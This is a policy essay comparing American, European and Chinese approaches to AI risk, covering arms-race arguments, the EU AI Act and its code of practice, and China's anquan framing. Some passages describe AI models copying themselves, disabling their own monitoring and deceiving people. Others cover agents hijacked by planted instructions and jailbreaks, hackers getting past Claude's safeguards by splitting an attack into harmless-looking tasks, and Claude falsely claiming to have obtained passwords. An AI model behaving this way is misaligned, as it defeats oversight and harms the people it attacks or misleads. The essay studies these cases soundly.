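Suppose an American company reports that its new model can break into the control systems of most power stations, and two senators believe it. One wants the company to hold the model back until the power stations have fixed the flaws. The other expects a Chinese laboratory to have the same ability within months, so she wants American defenders to have the model now and the company to start on a better one. Both read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about the rival and how long the American lead will last.

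In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned the Senate of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, but also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

People who want their country to race ahead in AI have little reason to deny that a model is dangerously capable. This may help such findings gain acceptance in both parties, but anyone who publishes one in the hope of slowing development may speed it up instead.

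Findings about loss of control are harder to use as an argument for racing rivals to build advanced AI. If a model ignores its operators, building it first brings no advantage, and a rival that builds one endangers itself as well. Supporters of racing have to dispute the evidence or argue that engineers will fix the problem in time. Loss of control weakens the case for racing more than any other risk does, although security officials have the least practice in dealing with it. It is also the risk for which supporters of racing have the most motive to doubt the evidence.

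### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race has led the American military to accept AI systems under standards it would reject for other equipment. They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now both estimate risks and decide how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis during the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

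Critics accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrow engineers' terms and change what they mean. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have used the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. Engineers also grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed, and a promise to avoid catastrophe can't be graded this way. The lowest grade allows failure up to 10% of the time and the highest no more than 0.01%.

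Their criticism is strongest where the military already knows what it wants a model to do. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements. Deciding whether a model should recommend targets likewise requires tests of that task, and a high score on general puzzles is little help. But people can also use a general-purpose model in ways nobody planned. Certifying it for one job does not show whether it could help a criminal make a weapon, which has to be tested separately.

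The Cold War is also a less clear precedent than they suggest. The rivalry that produced Starr's careful limit for power stations also produced haste with nuclear weapons. Abiri cites a 2017 study by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard's Belfer Center, which found that the leaders of the nuclear weapons programme went ahead with tests without knowing how they would affect the atmosphere, because they worried more about failing to deter the enemy.

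Khlaaf and Myers West regard the risk of human extinction from AI as speculative and do not want security officials to take it more seriously. They blame "AI safety" organisations and AI companies for using it to displace established engineering methods.

### Do security claims close off debate?

Abiri argues that when officials equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a question of survival, and light regulation starts to look like the only patriotic option. Companies have encouraged this framing. In its March 2025 advice on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state rules could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies would have gained from lighter rules,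 which is a reason to check their claims about China but doesn't make those claims false.

Abiri calls the resulting argument "nearly irresistible", but it did not stop the Senate from easily removing the moratorium. Security claims can also justify more scrutiny. Trump's own order of June 2026 cited national security as a reason for officials to see new models before release.

His argument is more convincing about international agreements. He notes that the Bletchley Declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again, and he blames great-power rivalry for this. A first summit might have produced little more even without that rivalry, but governments that expect to race have an obvious reason to avoid binding limits.

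### The defence of a national lead

Supporters of a national lead can accept many of these criticisms, because their best arguments don't require deregulation. One comes from the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who wrote in 1968 that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, since that side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. Others want democracies to lead so that AI develops with democratic values. A third argument is that safety researchers learn how advanced models fail by working with them, so a country that falls behind could be left studying outdated problems. Abiri answers that researchers who already have full access still cannot prevent models from deceiving people. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't show that researchers would do better with less access.

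Research on technology races provides further support. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, mathematical models suggest that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A country whose rival is one month behind will hesitate to spend two months on testing, while a country with a two-year lead can do so and stay ahead. This is a good argument for preserving a lead by protecting AI models from theft and restricting chip exports, and it is compatible with strict testing at home.

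However, a government gets no safety from its lead if it is unwilling to give up any of it. The same research found that even investment in safety can backfire by encouraging countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. Suppose a government will deploy any system with less than a 10% chance of disaster. Its current system has an 18% chance, so it waits a year for a version with a 4% chance. If a new safety technique halves the current system's risk to 9%, the government deploys it at once and accepts more than twice the 4% risk it would otherwise have taken. To benefit from the technique, it would still have to wait for the later version, whose risk would now be 2%.

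### What secrecy costs

Once officials treat AI as a security matter, they can classify the evidence. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that security agencies can also restrict who takes part in important AI programmes and influence how everyone else understands the danger. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that in military uses, classification adds to the secrecy that companies already maintain.

Classified evidence is much less persuasive to people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose a secret test result is 20 times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it isn't. An official who sees the result, and who began at even odds, should become 95% confident that the model is dangerous. The public hears only the government's statement that it is dangerous. Suppose a citizen also began at even odds, and thinks the government would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it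 were false. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so the citizen should end up only 57% confident.

That 60% reflects what people think of whoever is in office. Republicans and Democrats swapped places on trusting the government to regulate AI after the presidency changed hands, so the same announcement would probably convince different people under different presidents. When the evidence is secret, outsiders who might have checked a claim about a model must instead decide whether the administration is honest, which the parties already disagree about. Foreign governments have even less reason to believe the announcement, especially if it concerns one of their own companies.

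Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would help the next person who tried. Officials can still publish how they ran the test, how many attempts they made and how often the model succeeded, while withholding the instructions it gave. They could also let experts chosen by both parties read the rest and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion, though this will persuade people only if the experts are free to say that it doesn't.

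Most evidence about loss of control needs less protection. An attacker could copy little from a log that shows a model switching off its own monitoring, so a government that classifies the log gains little security and makes the evidence much less persuasive.

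## How European governments frame AI risk

The European Union regulates AI mainly as a product that can injure people or violate their rights. Since 2024, concern about these harms has competed with concern that Europe is falling behind economically and depends on foreign technology. The economic concern helped delay part of the EU's main AI law in 2026, and legislators cited no new evidence about risk to justify the delay. European politicians have mostly not split over AI along party lines, but the available surveys don't show that left-wing and right-wing voters are closer together on AI in Europe than in the United States.

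### Risk as a property of products

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In a note on the draft law, the Council of the EU (2024), which represents the member states, explained that it addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The law excludes national security. Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, so discrimination is central to the European law, whereas American officials removed it from their institute's work.

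The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mostly by how people use them. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. "High-risk" systems include safety parts in products such as medical devices, and programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act also requires disclosure when people are talking to a chatbot or looking at an AI-generated picture. It adds few requirements for most other software.

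Under the EU's AI Act, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if nobody has shown that it is biased. The company that supplies it must provide evidence later, in the conformity assessment, that it meets requirements such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A company that follows official European technical standards gets a "presumption of conformity", as the legal introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

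An inspector can check all this without an opinion on whether AI in general is dangerous, so the checks are less likely to be seen as taking a political side. But someone still had to decide which uses belong on the list and how much error a standard should tolerate. Those decisions involve values, which is easy to overlook once they become technical requirements.

### Systemic risk and the burden of proof

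General-purpose models don't fit this scheme well, because they have no single use. For the most capable ones, legislators added the idea of "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as large-scale harm. The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52*, covers public security and society as a whole as well as health and rights. The Act can therefore deal with a model that helps someone make a pathogen, but it treats the model as an unsafe product.

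The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if tests show "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes such capabilities once a developer has used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model, a threshold that measures computing rather than harm. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do.

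This presumption determines how a model is treated when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer trains a model with twice the threshold amount of computing, and tests for dangerous abilities are inconclusive. In Europe, the model stays in the systemic-risk category until its developer shows otherwise. The American institute's mandate directs it towards "demonstrable" risks, so it has less reason to act on an inconclusive test. The two governments could therefore treat the model differently even if they interpret the test in the same way.

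### Loss of control in the code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers of systemic-risk models must always assess under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code therefore calls for developers to assess loss of control even if no accident has happened and no one has proved that it is possible.

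Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers assess a model's risks before each major decision, such as releasing the model or starting a large training run, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They identify the risks, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and assess the model again. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often expects them to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also send a report to the Commission's AI Office before release. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

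The code thus produces evidence about loss of control that no European or American agency would otherwise be sure to receive. Its main weakness is that developers judge whether their own risks are acceptable, an arrangement Khlaaf and Myers West criticised. The AI Office can question a developer's reasoning, but it starts from evidence the developer gathered.

Meta refused to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts, particularly on copyright, would harm innovation. So at least one American company that disliked European regulation was willing to accept the part about catastrophic risk.

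### Competitiveness and sovereignty

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, formerly Italy's prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on the EU's weak economic growth. He noted that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European and argued that heavy, inconsistent regulation was one reason. A year later he called for a pause in the next stage of the AI Act, the requirements for high-risk AI systems, until Europe better understood their drawbacks.

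Draghi's argument is about the cost of rules, and he could make it while accepting everything researchers have found about biased hiring software. His dispute with the law's defenders is about policy, although it includes factual questions about costs.

European leaders adopted much of this language at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance attacked excessive regulation. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. That same week the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

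European governments also spoke of technological sovereignty, meaning that Europe should have enough of its own chips, data centres and models not to depend on other countries. This goal can support either strict or loose AI rules. A government might enforce the rules firmly to show that foreign companies must obey European law, or relax them so that a European developer such as the French company Mistral can catch up. The goal could also give Europeans a reason to welcome bad news about American models, since faults found in those models help the case for buying European ones.

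### Why the high-risk duties came late

The Omnibus law, which entered into force in July 2026, loosened some of the AI Act's rules and tightened others. The table lists some of its main changes and the reasons stated for them in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Subject | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Duties start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 | Standards, guidance and national authorities were late |
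| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 | The same |
| Teaching staff about AI | A weaker duty for companies | Too burdensome, especially for small companies |
| AI in machinery | Mostly moved to the separate law on machinery | The two laws might overlap |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | A new ban on AI systems for making them | "Nudification" apps had spread |
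| Checking AI for bias | More companies may use sensitive personal data for this | Finding discrimination is in the public interest |

These reasons come from the law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators explain their decisions. In the recitals on the delay, legislators argue that companies could not sensibly comply with the rules before the standards existed. They do not claim in any of these recitals that hiring software or medical AI had turned out safer than they thought in 2024. The European Commission likewise justified its proposal by citing practical problems that companies and others had raised during consultations in 2025.

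New evidence of harm led to a stricter rule in the Omnibus. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude pictures had become common since the original Act, so legislators banned them. The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. A tester can check whether the results are reproducible by entering the same request several times.

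The missing standards may not be the only reason for the delay, since the recitals also mention competitiveness. The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The final law fixed those dates, so companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early. Late standards alone can't justify that, but a fixed date is easier for companies to plan around and prevents further slippage if the standards are late again. Economic pressure probably made legislators more willing to delay, though the missing standards were a real problem.

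The Omnibus delayed by 16 months the requirement for companies to test and document their high-risk AI systems, which would have applied from August 2026. Many records that would have given better evidence about these systems may not exist during that period. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in 2025, and it gave the AI Office clearer powers to inspect and fine companies whose AI systems it supervises. People who describe the law as a European retreat from AI safety are therefore right about high-risk uses such as hiring software, but not about loss of control, which the duties on general-purpose models cover.

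### How a safety test becomes a trade dispute

American officials had accused the EU of protectionism over its technology rules before the AI Act existed. Trump repeated that complaint in a memorandum of 21 February 2025, threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burdened American technology companies. He also told officials to examine whether European or British policies pushed those companies to restrict speech. His main targets were the EU's laws on social media and on the market power of large platforms, not the AI Act.

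Someone who already holds this view can easily extend it to AI. An American conservative may hear "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks in the code, as another word for misinformation. ALLAI also lists harm to democratic processes as an example of a risk that developers may have to consider. The computing threshold applies to companies from any country, but American companies train many of the largest models, so much of the burden falls on them.

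European officials answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market, and that its rules bind every company that sells there. The AI Act does apply to all of them, and the French company Mistral also signed the code of practice. But a rule that applies to every company can still cost foreign ones more, so equal treatment in the text does not by itself disprove protectionism.

The Trump administration tried to stop American states from regulating AI, which suggests that it opposes Europe's AI rules because it objects to such regulation, and not simply out of hostility to Europe. National rivalry would be a better explanation if the same officials accepted a safety requirement from an American agency and rejected an identical one from the European Union.

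Suppose the AI Office finds an American company's tests for loss of control inadequate and asks the company to repeat them before a release. The office considers this an ordinary product check, but an official in Washington sees a two-month delay in which a European competitor can win customers. That advantage is real whether or not anyone in Brussels intended it. The two governments may then argue about trade and never discuss whether the original tests were adequate.

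### Left, right and AI in Europe

European politicians have often divided over AI by national interest more than by party. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments, led respectively by the centre, the centre-left and the right, jointly resisted binding rules for general-purpose models. France and Germany both had promising young AI companies to protect. The European Parliament nevertheless approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Most of the large party groups supported it, though that doesn't prove they agreed on the facts about AI risk.

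A survey in seven countries suggests that ideology has little to do with how the public wants AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

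People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly 56% to 44%. The other two choices mattered only about a quarter as much. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky, but hardly differed between left and right.

This last result can't show whether Europeans are less divided than Americans, because it combines all seven countries. Americans made up only 14% of the sample, so if left and right differed by 10 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the combined gap would be about 1.4 points. Germany was also the only EU member in the study.

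The study offers one possible reason why governments worry more about competitiveness than voters do. Among people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these. Politicians and their advisers mostly belong to the first group. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it too combines data from all seven countries.

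For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans in March 2024 how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The last two columns show how the rating changed with each step to the right on a 7-point political scale, after accounting for party, age, gender and other characteristics.

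| Feature | Average, US | Average, Germany | Per step right, US | Per step right, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Blocking dangerous or illegal content | 5.65 | 5.29 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | +0.02 | −0.13 |

Americans rated safety and fairness as more important than Germans did, contrary to the usual picture of cautious Europeans. Ideology mattered at least as much in Germany as in the United States. Its effect on views about blocking dangerous content was statistically significant only in Germany. The effect of ideology differed significantly between the two countries only for views about promoting social values. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that this effect was stronger among Americans, but their separate results for each country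 show that it was stronger among Germans.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the division in Germany, because Germans clustered nearer the middle of the political scale. Between people one standard deviation apart on their own country's scale, the gap over bias is about 0.2 points in both countries. In the United States, party and ideology overlap so much that accounting for party hides some of the effect of ideology. The safest reading is that left and right differed only slightly in either country in early 2024, and that Germans were not clearly less divided than Americans.

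The survey is also relevant to the charge of censorship. Germans supported free speech in principle slightly more than Americans did, at 5.87 against 5.56 out of 7. Germans who supported it more strongly also cared more about blocking dangerous AI content, while among Americans the two attitudes were unrelated. Many people may not regard a chatbot's answers as anyone's speech. However, the question was about choosing a service, and someone who wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may still object to a government requiring it.

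## How China frames AI risk, and how rivals read each other's findings

The ordinary Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese AI policy uses it for the risk that chatbots will spread forbidden political views and for the risk that AI systems will escape human control, but the binding rules deal mostly with chatbots. In two prominent American findings about Chinese models and Chinese hackers, the measurements were better supported than the claims about China that officials and companies added to them.

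### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and appears in the terms for food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security. Translators must choose between the two English words each time, and their choice affects what foreign readers expect. Some English versions of China's 2024 technical standard for chatbots have "safety" in the title and others have "security". An American who sees "safety" may look for rules about runaway systems and find a list of banned political statements, while a reader who sees "security" may expect a text about hackers and miss the standard's brief warning about machines that copy themselves.

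The argument over renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute almost disappears in Chinese, because a Chinese writer would ordinarily translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*. China's counterpart to the institute, launched in 2025, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development first.

Recent Chinese policy documents use a precise term, *shikong* (失控), which specifically means loss of control. But the broader word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security, makes it easy to put the same people in charge of censorship and technical safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online speech, also oversees much of the country's AI regulation.

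### What Chinese policy puts first

In 2014 President Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" concept of national security that covered eleven fields, including culture, the economy, the environment and technology. Officials have since added others, such as AI. The National Security Law of 2015 calls the people's security the purpose of national security work and political security its foundation. Political security means above all the Communist Party's hold on power.

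Securitization theory is awkward to apply to China because "security" is part of the normal language of government there, and officials don't need an emergency to invoke it.

China's strictest AI rules protect the political order. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The 2024 standard for testing chatbots lists 31 risks, eight of them in the socialist values category. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything political.

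Misuse and loss of control appear mainly in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee on cybersecurity published in September 2024. It warns that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also says future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

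China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. Most of the Chinese plan concerns development, such as sharing computing power and skills with poorer countries. One of its thirteen points deals with *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and calls for risk testing, emergency responses and shared information about threats.

| Concern | Main Chinese text | Force |
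|---|---|---|
| Political stability | National Security Law, 2015 | Binding law |
| Control of content | Generative AI measures, 2023, and the 2024 standard | Binding measures, with a standard that regulators use to judge chatbots |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024 and 2025 | Guidance, alongside ordinary criminal law |
| Loss of control | *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024 and 2025 | Mostly guidance |

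China has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. Until it passes, the penalties for Chinese developers are much clearer when a chatbot insults the Party than when it evades its operators' control.

### What Chinese researchers say

Chinese scientists disagree about frontier risk, as American ones do. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, several responded to the American executives who wanted to slow frontier development. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who directs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a narrow exception that still covers much of what people mean by loss of control.

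Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. American critics of Anthropic make a similar argument about regulatory capture. But Gong also wants the law to require companies to report incidents, and he compares AI to civil aviation, where strict rules and innovation coexist. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University raised a worry closer to Amodei's, that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

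In March 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers at a meeting in Beijing. They agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models had already crossed this line. They gave each model the tools to run commands on a computer, told it to make a working copy of itself, and left it to solve any problems that came up. Llama, from the American company Meta, succeeded in half of its trials, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in nine out of ten. The models were following an instruction, on a machine that already held their files, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would try this unprompted or could get past real defences. It is still useful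 evidence about reception, because Chinese scientists published a worrying result in which the Chinese model copied itself more often than the American one.

### Is Beijing's concern sincere?

Some Western analysts think Beijing discusses AI risk mainly for diplomatic advantage. Talk of shared danger supports China's case against American export controls and appeals to countries that fear exclusion from AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Xi has urged the United Nations to lead on regulation. China can expect more support there than in a group of American allies.

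The best evidence against a purely diplomatic motive comes from documents that officials write for each other and few foreigners read. A Communist Party resolution of July 2024 called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and the government's emergency plan of February 2025 mentioned AI alongside natural disasters and epidemics. But Beijing could easily have issued these documents even if nobody there feared frontier AI, and because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", it is unclear which danger officials had in mind.

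A decision that required some sacrifice would be stronger evidence that China takes AI risk seriously. If regulators held back a leading Chinese model because it had evaded oversight in a test, for example, the decision would be hard to dismiss as pure posturing. No such case is publicly known, though few American examples would have met that standard before 2026 either.

Sincere and strategic motives can also coexist. A party that puts political control first has its own reasons to fear software that nobody controls. Motives can be mixed outside China too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued talks on AI safety for what Washington could learn about Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities. We can't tell from this strategic interest whether those officials also worry about accidents. Most plausibly, Chinese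 leaders are concerned about loss of control but have not yet given up much because of it.

### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the renamed American institute, published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all the benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

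The security results were the most striking. In one test, CAISI had models work as agents, carrying out ordinary tasks through tools such as email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they handled. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow those instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, CAISI used a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its rules. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

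A ratio such as "12 times" doesn't show how often something happens. The ratio would be the same if the American agents failed 1% of the time and DeepSeek's 12%, or if the figures were 5% and 60%. The jailbreak result is clearer because it gives both rates, and no plausible sampling error could explain the 86-point gap between them.

The main objection to the security tests is that they may have compared models with different levels of protection. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their downloadable files, while people normally use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their makers' own services, which can add further safeguards. In a *Nature* paper that same month, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and said that the separate filter on its own service raised this considerably. CAISI's figure is therefore a good guide for a company that runs the downloaded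 model without a filter, but a poorer one for someone who uses DeepSeek's app. The fairest American comparison for the downloadable models is gpt-oss, which anyone can also download.

CAISI's finding on price went out of date fastest. One American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, but the day before CAISI published, DeepSeek had released a newer model and cut its prices by more than half. If a job cost $100 on the older DeepSeek model, it would cost $65 on the American one and $50 on a model at half the old price, provided that model needed as much computing as the older one. CAISI's measurement could be accurate and still have been out of date when it was published.

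CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Someone had to judge which narratives were inaccurate, so values could influence this result more easily than that of the hijacking test. But the direction of the result is unsurprising, because Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to train models this way. A model that gives the Party's account of Taiwan is safer under the Chinese standard and riskier under CAISI's.

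### What officials inferred from it

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* claims, based on these results, that the models may endanger American national security. Other statements were less cautious. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) notes that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called reliance on them "dangerous and shortsighted".

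The tests showed that R1-0528 was easy to hijack, but not that DeepSeek or the Chinese government intended it to be. A weakness that any criminal can exploit is also a poor tool for a spy agency. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called the evaluation a political attack presented as science and objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware. He is right that it found neither, but a hijacked agent can email a user's passwords to a thief even if nobody planned the weakness.

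CAISI's mandate already gave foreign readers a reason to discount its findings, and the phrase "adversary AI" gives them another. They have less reason to discount the hijacking and jailbreak results, because other people can download the same models and run similar tests. Independent replication by a laboratory in a third country would make those results more credible than any defence from CAISI could.

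A later CAISI evaluation was harder to dismiss as propaganda. NIST describes DeepSeek V4 as the most capable Chinese model to date across the fields it tested. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
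| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

On the first four tests, DeepSeek is level with GPT-5.5 or up to 6 points behind. On PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private, it is 34 points behind. One explanation is that the models' training data included the public questions or similar ones. PortBench may also be harder, since the two American models are also 18 points apart on it.

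Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also means a sceptic in Beijing cannot check whether they are fair. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing old questions after replacing them. The other private test in the evaluation, ARC-AGI-2, comes from an outside organisation, so readers who distrust the American government can also look at results on a test it did not write.

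### Anthropic's report of Chinese espionage

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, which attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic said the group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

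Anthropic could observe much of this directly because it had the accounts, the hackers' instructions and Claude's responses, and could count the requests. It could also see in the logs that Claude made mistakes, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic reported these errors although they made the attack look less impressive, which is a modest reason to believe the rest of its report. It also had to correct a passage that greatly overstated how fast the requests came.

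The share of work done by AI is less certain because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. Suppose Claude scans a thousand addresses and a person chooses which one to attack. If we count actions, Claude did nearly all the work, even though the person made the most important decision.

The claim about China required a further inference. Investigators usually attribute an attack by comparing the attackers' targets, methods, infrastructure and working hours with those of known groups. Anthropic did not publish the evidence outsiders needed to make this comparison, such as the network addresses and files that security firms often release after an attack. Some of it may have been too sensitive to release, but readers had to take the attribution on trust.

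China denied involvement, and its officials said that such accusations should rest on evidence. The denial is weak evidence, because a government would deny espionage whether or not it was responsible. But the request for evidence was reasonable, and several Western security specialists made it too. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the lack of technical details. Dan Tentler, an American researcher, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users did. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, told an American senator alarmed by the report that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him.

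Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to publicise the story. It had stopped serving Chinese-owned companies two months earlier and supported export controls on chips. But it also said in the report that criminals had fooled its own product, which a company would be unlikely to invent.

Whether a Chinese agency directed the hackers and whether AI can carry out most of an attack are separate questions. Hospitals and banks would still need to prepare for automated attacks if Anthropic was wrong about China, and China might still have been spying even if Anthropic exaggerated the automation. Readers who accept or reject both claims together based on their feelings about China or Anthropic are judging the evidence by its geopolitical or political associations.

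Beijing makes similar accusations. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said that the American National Security Agency had used 42 specialised tools to attack the centre that keeps China's official time. American officials responded by citing Chinese hacking. Anyone who wants more proof from Beijing than from Anthropic, or the reverse, should be able to point to a difference in the evidence.

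### Evidence from neither capital

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, tries to give governments a common account of the science. Countries nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. In climate science, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line. The AI report's process keeps diplomats from weakening the text, but it also lets a government back the report without accepting any particular sentence in it.

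More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including China, Britain and the European Union. The United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version, although the Biden administration had supported the first edition. The science had not weakened since then, so the most likely explanation is the change in American policy, though Washington may also have objected to parts of the text. American conservatives can now describe the report as one that China supports and their own government doesn't, but neither government's position is evidence of whether the report is accurate.

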